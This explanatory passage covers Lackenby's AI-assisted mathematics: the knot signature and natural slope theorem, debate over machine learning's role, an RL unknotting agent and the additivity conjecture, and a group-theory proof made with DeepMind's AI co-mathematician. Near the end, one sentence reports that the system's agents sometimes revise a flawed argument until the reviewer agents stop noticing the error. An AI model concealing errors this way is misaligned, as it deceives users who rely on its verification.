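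The largest c required by any knot in the data was about 0.234, and the team conjectured that 0.3 is always enough. Working through the estimates in the proof gives a far larger constant, around 10¹². The theorem establishes that the relationship exists, but only the data show how close it usually is. The data also suggest that the injectivity radius is rarely very small, even for knots of large volume.

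A second theorem does not use the injectivity radius. It adds a correction to the natural slope for each very short closed geodesic that links the knot an odd number of times. The error is then at most a constant times the volume. In the three-strand example, half the natural slope changes by −4.5q and the signature by −4q, and the correction accounts for the 0.5q difference.

The result suggests that the exceptional slopes for Dehn surgery on a knot should tend to cluster around −2σ(K). This is because Lackenby's theorem from 2000, that slopes longer than 6 are not exceptional, implies that every exceptional slope p/q other than 1/0 lies within 6/|q| of minus the natural slope. The (−2, 3, 7)-pretzel knot, which has twelve crossings, has signature −8 and natural slope about −18.2. Apart from 1/0, its exceptional slopes are 16, 17, 18, 37/2, 19 and 20, all close to both −2σ(K), which is 16,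 and minus the natural slope, about 18.2. Lackenby and his co-authors believed that nobody had noticed this pattern before. The collaboration's result also gives a lower limit, from hyperbolic measurements alone, on the number of handles of any surface in the four-dimensional ball whose edge is the knot.

### How much did machine learning contribute?

On 1 December 2021, the University of Oxford announced in *Machine learning helps mathematicians make new connections* that mathematicians had for the first time worked with AI "to suggest and prove new mathematical theorems". The same day, DeepMind wrote in *Exploring the beauty of pure mathematics in novel ways* that mathematicians who had reviewed the work considered the results the first significant mathematical discoveries made with machine learning.

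Nine days later, Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, replied that the AI had neither suggested nor proved a theorem. He divided the knot project into eleven steps and found machine learning in only two: training the network to predict the signature, and finding the three inputs that mattered. People chose the invariants, devised the natural slope, stated both conjectures, suspected that the first was false and proved the second. "All the hard work was done by the human mathematicians," he told Quanta Magazine. The software that computed the invariants was not AI, and Davis thought it was almost certainly more sophisticated than the network.

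Davis also doubted that the task needed deep learning. Neural networks are most useful when thousands of inputs, such as the pixels of an image, all matter in complicated ways. In this task, a few inputs determined most of the answer through a simple formula, and there were millions of examples, so he expected conventional statistics to do just as well. He objected to the phrase "guiding intuition" in the Nature paper's title, because a list of important inputs doesn't help anyone understand why they are important. Davis accepted the team's account of what it had done, and said that he knew very little about knot theory.

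Lackenby and Juhász had made more modest claims than the press releases. Juhász said that machine learning can uncover interesting conjectures "when guided by mathematical intuition", and Lackenby called it "a genuinely useful tool". According to Oxford Mathematics, there are so many knot invariants that progress would have been difficult without machine learning. In his 2023 abstract, Lackenby described the method as "fairly simple supervised learning". These statements are consistent with Davis's list of steps, and the disagreement is over how useful it is to learn which few invariants to look at.

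The knot theory paper gives Davis some support. It credits machine learning with revealing the link between the signature and the real part of μ, but it also describes initial scatter plots of various pairs of invariants, in which this link was the strongest and most surprising. Someone who had plotted these two quantities against each other could have seen the relationship without a network, but they would first have needed a reason to compare them, because the two belong to different branches of the subject.

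Later experiments showed that much smaller networks are enough. *KAN* (2024) introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection where an ordinary network learns a single number. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network with about 200 adjustable parameters predicted the signature with 81.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 78 per cent for DeepMind's network of about 300,000. It relied mainly on the same three inputs. A group at Georgia Tech then reached 80 per cent with an ordinary network of only 60 parameters, so the new design was not essential. *CVKAN* (2025), which adapts the design to complex numbers, again found the meridian and longitude to be the most relevant inputs.

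These results support Davis's view that the pattern was simple enough to find with much more modest tools. They don't show that anyone would have found it without the project, because the later researchers started from a table of invariants that Lackenby, Juhász and DeepMind had already compiled. The new networks also didn't easily replace the human step of finding a formula. The most accurate formula that *KAN* extracted scored 84.0 per cent, but it is a long mixture of exponentials, sines and tangents. The natural slope scored 83.1 per cent in the same comparison, and the software produced a formula resembling it only after the researchers had specified a ratio of two polynomials.

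*KAN* also tested whether a machine could have chosen the signature as the target. The researchers put the signature in with the 17 other quantities and trained 200 small networks to distinguish real knots from rows of shuffled data. The networks found three relationships, none of them new. One linked the signature to the real part of μ and λ, and mathematicians already knew the other two.

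## Work with AI since 2021: unknotting, network design and an assisted proof

### An agent that unknots diagrams

After the signature theorem, Lackenby and Juhász worked with DeepMind on another old invariant, the unknotting number. A crossing change passes one strand of a knot through another, so that the upper strand at a crossing becomes the lower one. The unknotting number is the smallest number of these changes needed to turn the knot into the unknot, with any amount of ordinary movement in between. It is 1 for both the trefoil and the figure-eight knot, but no known algorithm computes it for every knot. It was still unknown for 660 of the 2,978 knots with up to 12 crossings, according to the project's paper, *The unknotting number, hard unknot diagrams, and reinforcement learning* (Applebaum, Blackwell and colleagues, 2024).

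Unknotting a knot can take more crossing changes in its simplest diagram than in another. The only ten-crossing diagram of the knot 10_8 needs three, but some other diagrams need only two. Finding the smallest set of changes is hard even within one diagram. Changing every crossing gives the mirror image, so if changing one set of crossings unknots a diagram, changing all the others instead does too. This halves the number of sets to check, but a diagram with n crossings still has 2^(n−1) of them, or nearly 10^60 when n is 200.

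The team used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) improves by trial and error. The agent works on one fixed diagram as follows:

1. Compute invariants of the diagram, and of every diagram that is one crossing change away.
2. Feed these numbers to a neural network, which picks a crossing.
3. Change that crossing and compute the invariants again.
4. Stop on reaching the unknot or a limit on the number of steps.

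The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the unknot and 0 otherwise. A reward earned after m changes counts as γ^(m−1), where γ is between 0 and 1, so training favours short sequences. At first the agent kept returning to diagrams it had already visited, so the team barred it from revisiting the same values of two invariants, the Alexander and Jones polynomials. This cut its failure rate on diagrams with 50 to 100 crossings from 0.49 to 0.05 per cent. The trained agent could often find a smallest possible set of changes in diagrams with up to 200 crossings.

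In a preliminary experiment, a network predicted whether a given crossing belonged to a smallest unknotting set with up to 88 per cent accuracy, against a baseline of 50 per cent. Polynomial invariants accounted for nearly all of its success, and the Jones polynomial was by far the most useful input. Applebaum and colleagues suspect that the Jones polynomial contains information about unknotting that nobody has yet identified. A similar clue had led to the natural slope in 2021, but this time the researchers did not derive a formula.

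An unknotting sequence gives only an upper bound on the unknotting number, since a shorter sequence may exist. To find the exact value, the team needed a matching lower bound from an invariant such as the signature. One crossing change alters the signature by at most 2, so the unknotting number is at least half the signature's absolute value. The seven-crossing knot 7_1 has a signature of absolute value 6, so it needs at least three changes, and three are enough. By comparing the agent's sequences with several such bounds, the team determined the unknotting numbers of about 57,000 knots. Roughly 31,000 were random knots, and the rest came from a special family with large signatures. The method works only when the upper and lower bounds are equal, so these knots are not a fair sample of all knots.

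The search also produced a large collection of hard unknot diagrams, which, like the Culprit, need extra crossings before they can lose any. An earlier collection had 21 examples and two infinite families, and some of the 21 were not hard in this strict sense. The agent came across 5.9 million diagrams of the unknot that SnapPy had failed to simplify in 25 attempts. For each, the team listed every diagram reachable by the third Reidemeister move, which doesn't change the number of crossings, and checked whether any of them could lose a crossing. This confirmed 2,623,203 distinct hard diagrams, most with fewer than 35 crossings.

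SnapPy's strongest method also failed on 382 of these after at least 100,000 attempts on each, but they turned out to be hard mainly for SnapPy. In *RL unknotter, hard unknots and unknotting number*, Dranowski, Kabkov and Tubbenhauer (2026) trained another agent, which chooses Reidemeister moves instead of crossing changes. It untangled every diagram in the published file at least once in ten runs, and succeeded in about 95 per cent of all runs. These diagrams were in its training data, so the test does not show how well it would do on new ones.

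### When two knots are joined

The team had built the agent to attack an old conjecture that the unknotting number is additive under connected sum, the operation of cutting two knots open and joining their loose ends. Unknotting each part in turn unknots the sum, so the sum never needs more crossing changes than the two parts together. According to the conjecture, it never needs fewer either.

Signatures add when knots are joined. If two knots have signatures of the same sign, and each needs only the minimum number of crossing changes implied by its signature, joining them cannot reduce the total. Lackenby and his co-authors therefore joined knots whose signatures had opposite signs, so that they partly or wholly cancelled. They drew the two knots on top of each other so that the agent could also change crossings between them. In one experiment with 60 million diagrams, they forced it to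 change between two and five of those crossings. The agent never used fewer changes than the total for the separate knots.

It did refute a stronger conjecture, which would have implied additivity. The conjecture was that in any set of changes that unknots a connected sum, at least one can be moved so that it involves only one of the parts. The agent's sequences led to 20 counterexamples. By studying them, the mathematicians found a general construction and proved that it works for a wide range of pairs of knots. For each such pair, some diagram of the sum has an unknotting set of the expected size in which every change, made alone, produces a knot that is not a connected sum.

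The paper also worked out what would follow if the additivity conjecture were true. If a connected sum needs exactly five crossing changes, the knot reached after two changes in an unknotting sequence of five must need exactly three more, or the whole sequence could have been shorter. Similar reasoning gave the previously unknown unknotting numbers of 43 knots with up to 12 crossings. One was 12a981, which needs either two or three changes. Two changes turn it into the sum of 5_1 and the mirror image of 7_1. If that sum needs 2 + 3 = 5 changes, 12a981 must need three.

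In June 2025, Brittenham and Hermiller disproved the conjecture in *Unknotting number is not additive under connected sum*. They joined the knot 7_1 to its mirror image and unknotted the result with five crossing changes, rather than the 3 + 3 = 6 it would need if the conjecture were true. Two changes give a 14-crossing knot, one more gives a 15-crossing knot, and another two give the unknot, with some redrawing along the way.

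They had been working on a different question, and they credit the 2024 paper with the idea of asking what additivity would imply. Using it, they compiled 240 knots that would need four changes if additivity held, and one turned out to be a single change away from a knot that needs at most two.

Each of the 43 values therefore needs a new proof, though any of them may still be correct. For 12a981, the sum might need only four changes, and the argument would then show only that the knot needs at least two. The upper bounds still hold, but they were already in the standard database.

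The construction theorem is still true, but one reason to think it applies widely is now weaker. The theorem assumes that each knot has a shortest unknotting sequence in which no single crossing change produces the original knot joined to another one. Applebaum and colleagues called this assumption reasonable because a violation would contradict additivity. A violation would also mean that a connected sum can be easier to unknot than one of its parts, and Brittenham and Hermiller left open whether that can happen. The 57,000 unknotting numbers and the hard unknot diagrams do not depend on additivity.

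Later examples are simpler. Brittenham and Hermiller (2026), in *Unknotting number and connected sums*, showed that the sum of the figure-eight knot, which needs one crossing change, and 9_10, which needs three, needs at most three. They also drew a 35-crossing diagram of this sum in which three changes are enough, with no redrawing between them. The 2024 agent could handle much larger diagrams, but it could only work on those it was given, and nobody had given it a suitable diagram of this sum.

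Dranowski and colleagues avoided this limitation by redrawing the knot between changes. Their program found the same three-change sequence and others like it. They used these sequences to prove that infinitely many knots can be joined to the figure-eight knot without needing extra changes.

### Expander graphs for neural networks

Lackenby has also applied mathematics to the design of neural networks. A graph neural network processes data with a network structure, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, by passing messages between neighbouring nodes. Messages from distant nodes can get lost in bottlenecks. Expander graphs have few connections per node but no bottlenecks, and Lackenby had used them in group theory since at least 2005. *Expander Graph Propagation* (2022), which he wrote with Andreea Deac and Petar Veličković, a co-author of the Nature paper, proposes sending some of the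 messages along an expander instead of the original network. *Cayley Graph Propagation* (2024) built on this work. With Veličković and two others, Lackenby then studied networks in which information flows only forwards. *What makes a good feedforward computational graph?* (2025) compares patterns of connections by how quickly information spreads through them and how well they preserve it.

### Just finite presentations

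In 2026 Lackenby published a proof that he had produced with an AI system. It concerns groups, which are collections of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the symmetries of a square. A square has eight symmetries, and together they form the dihedral group of order 8. All of them can be built from a quarter-turn σ and a reflection τ. Three relations determine how these combine:

- σ⁴ = 1, since four quarter-turns change nothing;
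- τ² = 1, since reflecting twice changes nothing;
- τ⁻¹στ = σ⁻¹, since a quarter-turn seen in a mirror goes the other way.

A list of generators and relations like this is called a presentation. A presentation of a finite group is "just finite" if deleting any one of its relations leaves an infinite group. The one above is just finite. Without σ⁴ = 1, for example, the powers of σ would never repeat.

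Whether a presentation is just finite depends on how the relations are written. In the symmetries of a square, σ⁻¹ equals σ³, so writing the third relation as τ⁻¹στ = σ³ gives another presentation of the same group. This presentation is not just finite, because if σ⁴ = 1 is deleted, the other two relations still imply σ⁸ = 1 and define a group with only 16 elements.

Yiftach Barnea asked whether every finite group has at least one just finite presentation. His question is Problem 21.10 in the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. The problem belongs to the 21st edition, which Lackenby's *Every finite group admits a just finite presentation* (2026) dates to 2026. Human mathematicians had therefore not had decades to work on it, although the Notebook itself dates from 1965.

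### Replacing each relation by two

The proof uses an observation that Bernhard Neumann published in 1954. If two elements u and v satisfy u⁻¹vu = v² and v⁻¹uv = u², then both equal 1. The second relation gives u⁻¹v⁻¹uv = u⁻¹u² = u, and the first gives u⁻¹v⁻¹uv = v⁻²v = v⁻¹. So u = v⁻¹, and therefore u and v commute. The first relation then becomes v = v², so v = 1 and u = 1.

Start with any presentation of the group in which no relation is superfluous. Write each relation as r = 1, introduce a new generator b for it, and replace it by the pair r⁻¹br = b² and b⁻¹rb = r². Together the pair force r = 1 and b = 1, so the group is unchanged. The version of the dihedral group that was not just finite becomes:

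| Old relation | New pair |
|---|---|
| σ⁴ = 1 | σ⁻⁴aσ⁴ = a² and a⁻¹σ⁴a = σ⁸ |
| τ² = 1 | τ⁻²bτ² = b² and b⁻¹τ²b = τ⁴ |
| w = 1, where w = τ⁻¹στσ⁻³ | w⁻¹cw = c² and c⁻¹wc = w² |

It remains to show that deleting either half of a pair makes the group infinite. If we delete r⁻¹br = b², the other half still holds when r = 1, whatever b is. The powers of b can then all be distinct, so the group is infinite.

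Deleting b⁻¹rb = r² instead is harder. Let H be the group obtained from the original presentation by dropping r = 1 altogether. The new group is H glued to a second group, generated by r and b, along the powers of r. A group glued in this way is infinite if both pieces contain elements that are not powers of r. The second piece always does, but H might not.

If they did, H would be cyclic (generated by a single element). Setting r = 1 in H gives back the original group, which would then be cyclic too. The argument therefore works for every group that is not cyclic. For a cyclic group with n elements, Lackenby's paper uses a separate presentation with the relations x^(n+3) = y³ and x^(n+4) = y⁴. Together they give x = y and xⁿ = 1, while either one alone defines an infinite group.

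### Who did what

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician is a workspace in which several AI agents, based on the Gemini 3.1 Pro language model, work on a problem in parallel, some writing arguments and others reviewing them. Lackenby had access as a trusted tester. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the proof came about.

Lackenby typed in the problem, and the system set up one line of work to prove the statement and another to disprove it. One team of agents searched by computer for presentations that are not just finite, and found a general way to make them. The agents recognised that this did not settle the question, since a group has many presentations. When they submitted their report, a reviewer agent spotted a method that could prove the statement, and the team switched to writing that up.

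A reviewer agent then found a flaw in the new proof, and the system marked the proof as incorrect. The agents could not handle the case where the powers of r make up all of H. Lackenby read the failed proof anyway, thought it contained a "really, really clever proof strategy", and saw how to fill the gap. The system confirmed his repair and wrote out the complete argument.

Lackenby then generalised the theorem. A group has property (FA) if, whenever it acts on a tree (a branching network without loops), it leaves some point fixed. All finite groups and some infinite ones have this property. He showed that every finitely presented group with property (FA) has a finite presentation in which deleting any relation destroys the property. A similar result follows for a stronger condition called property (T). The system checked his revised paper and found two minor issues, which he fixed.

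The journal's referee noticed that the proof also covers groups that contain no non-abelian free subgroup, meaning no two elements whose products are entirely unconstrained. This gives corresponding results for several well-known classes of groups, including solvable groups. Lackenby rewrote the introduction and adjusted the proof to include these results. He left open whether a non-cyclic finite group always has a just finite presentation with as few generators as possible, since his construction adds a generator for every relation.

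The main idea therefore came from the AI system, and Lackenby supplied the step that completed the proof. The case shows that such a system can contribute the central strategy for proving a new theorem when an expert is reading its output, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. DeepMind chose which successes to publish, and although Lackenby tried several problems in topology and group theory, Zheng and colleagues describe the outcome of only this one. They also thank him for helping to design the workflow and interface, so he knew the tool better than most users would. Other testers "found it less effective for their work".

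A known weakness of the system's review process is that agents that cannot repair an argument sometimes keep revising it until the reviewers no longer notice the error. In Lackenby's case the reviewer's objection remained, and he knew from it exactly where to look.

Lackenby concluded that "the system works best when the user is familiar with the area". He did not see this as much of a drawback, because he saw little point in having it solve problems he knew nothing about. Gergely Bérczi, another early user, also found that using it well takes skill. Before starting, Bérczi wrote the system a note with background, known methods and suggested directions, whereas Lackenby had entered only the problem.

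Lackenby did not use AI for his July 2026 preprint on recognising the unknot. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the risks or governance of AI.
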